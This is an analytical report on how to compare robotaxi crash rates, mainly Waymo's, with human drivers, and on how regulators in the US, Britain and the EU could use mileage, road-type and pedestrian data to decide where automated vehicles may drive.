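However, the benefit was concentrated at night. According to Waymo, 189 of the 359 injury crashes its cars avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A fleet that mostly carried daytime commuters would probably prevent fewer crashes per mile, even with the same software.

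Neither source adjusts for weather, because nobody has human mileage broken down by weather. Waymo's cars stop operating in heavy rain, heavy fog and blowing sand, while people often keep driving. This difference can't matter much in the cities studied so far, because only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes but still counting the miles would raise the rate ratio only from 0.32 to 0.34. Snow could matter far more, but none of these cities gets much of it.

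The contrast is much bigger for speed limits. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's crash rate could still be nearly the same on these roads as elsewhere. If its cars drove half of their 50 million miles on such roads, they had 31 crashes in 25 million miles there and 33 in 25 million elsewhere. No public source gives the mileage by speed limit needed to check this. The police records also lack a speed limit for 24% of the human crashes.

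The contrast does show that the two groups drove on different roads. About 20% of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Even removing all of those human crashes and none of the miles would only lower Waymo's overall reduction from 68% to 61%, so this difference alone can't explain the result. The difference could matter more for severe crashes, which are more likely at high speed.

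### Which human drivers?

Both benchmarks measure how people actually drive, including those who are drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues say it is also legitimate to compare the cars with how well a person could drive.

Waymo already uses a stricter standard in simulation, a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. There is no equivalent crash rate from real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Such drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match the hub's figure for Waymo.

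Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be a closer match for the trips that robotaxis make. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Jang) compared the crash rates of Waymo and Cruise with that of Uber drivers in San Francisco, and found Waymo's to be far lower than Cruise's.

The available ride-hailing data are hard to interpret. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of 5.6 million miles, driven mostly by ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, which found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Their own estimates for crashes of any severity in the city were 10.5 and 17.6 per million miles, depending on how they corrected for unreported crashes. They could not tell how minor an event had to be for the ride-hailing study to leave it out. A rate of 64.9 would make even Cruise look no worse than human drivers, so it is not a reliable benchmark for crashes recorded under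 other rules.

Neither source adjusts for drivers' ages. Weighting by location may capture some of the difference if younger or older people drive more in certain districts, but it can't separate the effect of age from the effect of the streets.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

The Swiss Re study offers the best evidence on vehicle age. Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims from other parties over 25.3 million driverless miles, according to Jang's summary. Swiss Re compared these with claims against all human-driven vehicles and, separately, with claims against human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

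| Human benchmark | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Model years 2018–2021 | −86% | −90% |

The reductions barely change because the newer cars had only moderately fewer claims per mile than average. Based on the percentages, they had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims per mile than all vehicles. Newer cars have better safety features, but their owners may also drive differently.

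Using insurance claims avoids having to decide which minor bumps the police would have recorded, and the claims don't come from crash reports that Waymo writes. But Waymo took part in the study and supplied the mileage. It also had only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers, which is too few for a precise estimate. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction in injury claims could be from about 71% to 99%.

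The location matching is also less precise than the hub's. Chen and colleagues describe how an earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, grouped human claims by the policyholder's home postcode and weighted them by Waymo's miles in each postcode. If someone from a quiet suburb crashes downtown, the claim counts towards the suburb. The earlier study also included freeway driving in the human benchmark, which probably made the benchmark too low for surface streets and made Waymo compare less favourably.

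### Independent checks

Noah Goodall, the engineer who adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for road type, told Understanding AI that Waymo has "been the best of the companies doing this". According to the article, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, the human baseline is the harder part of the comparison because Waymo's sensors record its own crashes.

Jang provides a partial check on the IIHS count. Jang used a language model and written rules to sort the crash narratives by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On a set of crashes like the one IIHS used, the model labeled 26.8% yes or maybe, compared with 21.6% for the human readers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its overall reduction would fall from 68% to about 61%. The model was not fully reliable, since its label changed in about 18% of tests that altered only irrelevant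 details.

Abdel-Aty and Ding, whose study Jang also describes, tried to match driving conditions without using mileage. They compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles (including those with supervised driver assistance), taken from California and federal reports, with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California police records. Automated vehicles did better in most of the matched situations, but not when turning or at dawn or dusk.

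Matching crashes on conditions is a sensible way to compare similar situations, but crash records alone can't show how often automated vehicles or human drivers drove in those conditions. Suppose a fleet crashes exactly as often per mile as human drivers at dusk, and one-fifth as often at all other times. Dusk crashes will make up a much larger share of the fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and the odds ratio for dusk will be 5, even though the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers at dusk. The two sets of records also have different reporting thresholds, because California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes with any property damage.

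## What should the figures decide about where systems may drive?

A crash rate describes roads that a fleet has already driven. To decide whether the fleet may use other roads, a regulator has to predict its rate there, by applying the fleet's existing rate in each road setting to the new area's mileage mix. The prediction is reliable only under these conditions:

- The fleet has already driven enough miles in every setting that the new area contains.
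- Each setting is about as dangerous for the fleet in the new area as in the old one. A steep street with trams and snow may not be.
- The system is the same, including its software, its sensors and whether a human supervises it.
- Both records count the same kinds of crash.

Tesla's record with FSD (Supervised) can't predict driverless operation on any road, because a driver was watching throughout.

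### Carrying a rate to another city

Waymo's data allow a rough test of whether its injury crash rate in some cities predicts its rate in another. In Phoenix and Los Angeles together, its cars had 110 injury crashes in 159 million miles, or 0.69 per million. At that rate, they would have had 57 in San Francisco, and they actually had 55.

Carrying over the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate works much less well. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 32% of the human rate. That ratio predicts about 175 crashes when applied to San Francisco's much higher human benchmark, three times the actual number. It predicts 49 with the IIHS benchmark for the wider San Francisco region, corrected for unreported crashes. A regulator should therefore predict the fleet's own rate first and then compare it with the local human rate, which is less risky than assuming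 that "82% fewer" will hold everywhere.

This test used cities that Waymo chose to enter when it judged its system ready, so it can't show how the cars would do in a place the company has avoided. The longer record is somewhat reassuring. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies put the crash rate of Google's self-driving programme, which became Waymo, 64% below that of human drivers, and Waymo's rate 55% below. Their figure of 68% suggests that the company has kept its advantage as its operating domain has grown.

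### From freeways to downtown

Now suppose a company has driven only on freeways, where it has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and applies to drive downtown.

The human benchmark on Waymo's safety hub gives an idea of the crashes that a system with only a freeway record would face on city streets. Of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers, 407 were rear-end, lateral, single-vehicle, secondary or motorcycle crashes, which also happen on freeways. The other 60% were mostly crashes at intersections or with pedestrians and cyclists, and a freeway record contains almost no information about those.

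If the 80% reduction carried over in full to the familiar crash types, and the fleet matched human drivers on the unfamiliar ones, its total would be 32% lower than theirs. If it instead had 50% more of the unfamiliar crashes than human drivers, its total would still be 2% lower. A regulator who looked only at the total would then see nothing wrong, even though the cars were hitting 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do.

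Even the 80% is on the high side, because stopping for a queue at a traffic light is a different task from following a car at 65 mph. The freeway record is useful evidence that the sensors, brakes and basic control work. Evidence that the system is safe downtown has to come from other sources, such as supervised driving on those streets, controlled tests with pedestrians, simulation and then a small driverless service.

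Waymo also relies on more than past crash rates. It approves each release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash rates afterwards to check that the process worked.

### What regulators require

Companies do not need a federal permit to start operating automated vehicles in a new US city. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, NHTSA looks for defects afterwards, and states decide who may operate the vehicles.

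NHTSA uses the Standing General Order to look for defects. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined requests to add mileage to the order's reporting requirements. It described the order as an early-warning system that was never meant to produce scorecards comparing technologies, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. It also declined to collect more detail on operating domains, so companies still report only whether the vehicle was inside its domain at the time of the crash. They must report any crash in which a driverless car or a car using supervised driver assistance hits a vulnerable road user. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for mileage reporting.

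Two bills in Congress would require mileage reporting. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to report their total miles every quarter, but they would not have to break them down by road or place. The requirement would end after five years. Crash reports would state whether a vulnerable road user was involved, a category that includes motorcyclists. Manufacturers would also need a safety case that describes the operating domain and shows that the system can respond to the vulnerable road users likely to be there, but the bill sets no maximum rate for crashes involving those road users.

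The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) comes much closer to what a regulator needs. Companies would report their monthly miles, broken down by county, software version, whether the road was a freeway, and whether anyone was in the car. They would also report every collision that injured a vulnerable road user or someone in another vehicle. The bill covers supervised driver assistance too. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a House version in July 2025 (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

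Neither bill had become law by mid-2026. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), House Energy and Commerce members advanced the SELF DRIVE Act 12–11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) records a May session on a broader vehicle bill, H.R. 7389. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that H.R. 7389 contains no major provisions on automated vehicles. It reports more agreement on trucks, with a House committee voting 62–2 for a framework that would require manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one.

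In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses testing and deployment within a stated operating domain, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers. IIHS notes that since 2014, companies testing in the state have had to report every crash that causes an injury or any property damage. Robotaxi companies also send the commission their miles and separate counts of collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

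The SELF DRIVE Act would bar states from requiring reports on the crashes it covers, including any in which a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. State agencies would get access to the federal records instead. California could therefore lose its separate counts unless the federal reports contained the same detail.

Great Britain sets a higher standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. No real-road crash rate exists for such drivers, who aren't drunk or distracted, so a company can't show that it meets the standard simply by quoting a ratio of crash rates. An authorisation covers particular locations and circumstances, but the Act itself doesn't require crash data broken down by road setting or type of victim.

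In the European Union, a manufacturer can seek an exemption under Article 39 of the vehicle approval law if existing rules don't allow its technology, but it must show at least equivalent safety. While the European Commission decides whether to authorise the technology across the EU, a national authority can grant provisional approval for its own country, which other countries may accept. Tesla has used this route for FSD (Supervised). When Tesla compiled its case, the system was available in North America, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, but in no European country.

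| Rule or proposal | Miles | Split by road setting | Split by type of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order (in force) | Not required | No, only whether the car was inside its operating domain | Any strike of a vulnerable road user is reportable |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Quarterly total, for five years | No | Vulnerable road user involved or not |
| AV Safety Data Act (bill) | Monthly | Freeway or non-freeway, and county | Injuries to vulnerable road users |
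| California's robotaxi reports (in force) | Quarterly | By stage of trip, not type of road | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately |
| Great Britain's 2024 Act | Not set in the Act | Authorisation names locations, but no crash split | No |
| Tesla's European application | Supplied by Tesla | Four road classes | No |

### Miles by month, place and mode

Teoh and colleagues propose that every company report its miles by month and location, and distinguish driverless from supervised operation and in-car from remote operators. They also want one main record per crash, the same injury scale and crash types as in police data, and a ban on redacting whole narratives. Researchers could then calculate crash rates directly from the federal files, without months of reading. IIHS President David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

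NHTSA's objection is partly about burden, but going by its own estimates, the extra work would probably be modest. The agency expects about 110 companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, at two hours per crash report. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, the companies would spend another 2,640 hours a year, an increase of 14%. Setting up the records would take more work at first, especially for carmakers whose customers do the driving. But NHTSA's recent changes saved about 12,100 hours, so the total would still be well below its old level.

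NHTSA's better argument is that defects show up in individual crashes, which investigators can examine without knowing the mileage. But ten similar crashes are much more alarming over one million miles than over a hundred million, so mileage would help the agency choose what to investigate. The companies aren't united against collecting it. *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police public transit* (2025), from Representative Kevin Mullin's office, reports that Waymo has supported federal mileage collection because it would allow "industry-wide analysis".

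The IIHS proposal has a real gap because it doesn't include miles by road type. A company could report a low monthly crash rate for Los Angeles while doing most of its driving on the city's freeways. Adding the Senate bill's split between freeways and other roads would fix the worst of this problem, though it would still group a downtown avenue with a suburban cul-de-sac.

### Approving one class of road at a time

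A regulator could also permit a system only on the classes of road where it has a good record. In its European application, Tesla makes separate requests for highways and for other roads. Each would allow the car to start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself and to stop reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. An authority could accept one request and refuse the other. Three more requests, about inattentive drivers, cornering forces and speed, are not divided by road type.

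Tesla found fewer serious collisions with FSD than with manual driving on all four classes of road, so its figures give no reason to allow the system on highways but not on streets. However, the figures leave out most collisions with pedestrians. This hardly matters for a highway permit, but it does for a city permit, because many of the people most at risk in a city are pedestrians.

The application also compares FSD's collision rate in North America with that of manually driven Teslas in Europe. This comparison is informative only if FSD would crash as rarely on European roads, which is what the authority has to decide. Tesla's tests on fixed European routes help somewhat. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and 99.7% of crosswalk tests, with no event that Tesla considered safety-critical. A 99.7% pass rate means about one failure in 333 crosswalk tests. That may be acceptable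 with an alert driver, depending on what counts as a failure, but it would need much closer study before anyone removed the driver.

The main objection to approval by road class is that trips often use more than one class of road. A robotaxi limited to freeways can't pick up passengers, and a supervised system that switches off at every exit hands control back to the driver just as the driving gets harder. Road classes are also crude, because two urban streets in the same class can have very different numbers of pedestrians. These are good reasons to draw the boundaries carefully and, where necessary, to approve whole routes, but they don't justify using a system's freeway record to judge its safety at crosswalks.

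### A separate condition for people outside the car

A stricter option is to refuse or withdraw permission if a fleet hits pedestrians or cyclists more often than human drivers do on the same streets, however low its overall crash rate is.

The argument for this is partly about fairness. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit from it, but a person crossing the road hasn't chosen the risk. If a fleet prevents hundreds of injuries to people in cars by a method that injures a few more people on foot, it makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk. Children, and adults who can't drive or can't afford a car, would suffer more than their share of the added injuries.

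Someone who cares only about total harm could reply that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so nearly everyone's overall risk could still fall. A strict condition might block that improvement and leave more people dead. This reply has some force, but the total should reflect how likely each injury is to be fatal. Injured pedestrians are about eight times as likely to die as injured car occupants, so an extra pedestrian injury should count as roughly eight occupant injuries when estimating lives saved. Even if total harm is still lower with the fleet, the people put at greater risk may have a fair complaint.

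The conflict may be rare in practice, which supports having a separate condition for pedestrian safety. Waymo's cars have reduced pedestrian injury crashes by a larger percentage than injury crashes overall, so such a condition would not restrict Waymo on present evidence. A company that did well on freeways but badly around pedestrians could keep its freeway permit, which would preserve most of the benefit without putting pedestrians at risk.

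The test is hard to write. If a company had to prove that its cyclist crash rate was below the human rate, Waymo would have failed on the IIHS data, which covered too few miles to show a difference either way. No new company could pass, because it would need a permit to drive the miles that the proof requires. If the regulator instead had to prove that the fleet was worse, a dangerous fleet could drive for a long time before anyone stopped it. A workable rule has to start with a limited permit and require more evidence as the miles increase.

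### Expanding in stages

Under staged expansion, a company starts with a few cars in a limited area, and the regulator sets in advance the results that would pause the service. The table shows two possible pause rules based on pedestrian injury crashes. It uses the hub's human benchmark of 0.34 per million miles and assumes that crashes vary only by chance.

| Miles in the stage | Expected of human drivers | Pause at | Chance of a pause if the fleet's risk equals that of human drivers | Twice the risk | Five times the risk |
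|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.7 | 5 crashes | 3% | 26% | 93% |
| 26 million | 8.9 | 15 crashes | 4% | 78% | over 99% |

The short stage would reveal a terrible system but miss most systems with twice the human risk. The longer stage, at 26 million miles, would usually reveal those too, but over that distance a fleet with twice the human risk would have about 18 pedestrian injury crashes, nine more than human drivers would. Waymo's fleet drives 26 million miles in under seven weeks, while a new company driving a million miles a month would need more than two years.

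Regulators also have to decide how often to check the figures. If they run a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, a fleet with the same crash risk as human drivers will probably fail eventually. They can avoid this by spreading the allowed chance of a false alarm across all the planned checks.

Crash counts shouldn't be the only trigger, because they didn't include Waymo's school bus violations. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the dragging in October 2023, when far too few pedestrian crashes had happened for any statistical test. A stopping rule could list such failures in advance, along with incomplete reporting. The Senate bill would help by requiring reports of when and where cars block traffic, emergency crews or public transport.

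Stopping a fleet that is safer than human drivers also leads to more crashes, because people will drive instead. At the hub's rates, replacing a week of Waymo's service (4 million miles) with the same mileage by human drivers would add about 12 injury crashes. If the human drivers covered only the miles that Waymo's cars drive with passengers, the increase would be about six. This is a reason to pause only the part of a service where the problem occurs. If cars are failing around school buses, a regulator can keep them off school bus routes at school hours while the rest of the service continues.

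### The cost of waiting

Some people think staged approval is still too slow. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared deploying automated vehicles when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In that comparison, early deployment prevented more harm.

Waiting for a safer system can lead to more deaths, as an invented example shows. Suppose automated cars take over another 1% of US driving each year for 20 years, with 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers in the first decade and 80% fewer in the second. If deaths would otherwise stay at the 2024 level of 39,254 a year, the cars would save about 51,000 lives. If the country waited ten years for the better system before letting the fleet start growing, they would save about 17,000 over the same 20 years.

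Nearly all of the large difference comes from having a bigger fleet once the good system arrives. Early deployment saves only about 2,200 lives in the first decade. Even if the early cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, deploying them at once would still save about 47,000 lives in the model. If a delayed fleet could catch up immediately, waiting would lead to only about 2,200 more deaths.

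The argument depends on whether caution now would slow the fleet's growth later. It might, because companies need income and experience to expand. But recklessness can slow growth too. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes, Uber's and Cruise's, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

The overall average is also too coarse for deciding where systems may drive. A model of total deaths can't show whether the early cars should start on freeways, in suburbs or downtown. A company can keep growing where its record is good while it gathers evidence elsewhere, so most of the benefit of early deployment is possible without opening every road at once. The argument against waiting is a good reason to reject a demand for perfection, but it doesn't justify ignoring a bad pedestrian record.

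### How much extra traffic would cancel the gain?

Total crashes can rise even if crashes per mile fall, provided robotaxis add enough miles. Waymo puts the break-even point at an 80% rise in total driving, but the actual figure depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace.

If robotaxis have an 82% lower crash rate per mile than human drivers, the number of crashes stays the same when they drive 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, miles for each human mile they replace. If they replace a share f of all human driving, total driving at that point has risen by f × (5.6 − 1).

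| Share of human driving replaced | Increase in total driving that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 18% | about 80% |
| 100% | 456% |

Waymo's 80% figure is therefore correct only if robotaxis replace about 18% of human driving. For a small fleet, a much smaller rise in total traffic would be enough, although the robotaxis would still have to drive 5.6 miles for every mile they replaced. The calculation assumes that the extra traffic does not change everyone else's crash rate.

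The threshold also depends on which crashes are counted. With the IIHS rate ratio of 0.32, it falls to 3.1 miles. For rear-end injury crashes, which Waymo's cars have reduced by only 48%, the threshold is 1.9 miles. Waymo's cars already drive about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger, so if each passenger would otherwise have driven a private car, the number of rear-end injury crashes would hardly change.

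How passengers would otherwise have travelled matters more than the empty miles. If a robotaxi drives 1.8 miles for each passenger-mile and has 18% of the human injury crash rate, it adds as many injury crashes per passenger-mile as a private car does in 0.32 miles. The service would therefore increase injury crashes if private cars would have covered less than 32% of the distance its passengers travel, with the rest covered by train, on foot or not at all. For pedestrian injury crashes, the threshold is about 13%. A city could estimate this share by asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

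Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than human Uber and Lyft cars. The extra empty driving would make little difference to crashes when passengers switch from those services. Even if Waymo's cars drove 15% more total miles for the same trips, the reduction in injury crashes would be 79% instead of 82%.

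A comparison with human drivers does not show whether robotaxis are safer for passengers who switch from public transport. Streetsblog quotes the transport researcher Todd Litman's estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders, and argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard for cities. Human drivers are still a sensible comparison for deciding on a robotaxi permit alone, because they drive most of the cars on the street. A city choosing between more robotaxis and more buses should compare deaths and injuries per passenger-mile, including those of people outside the vehicle.
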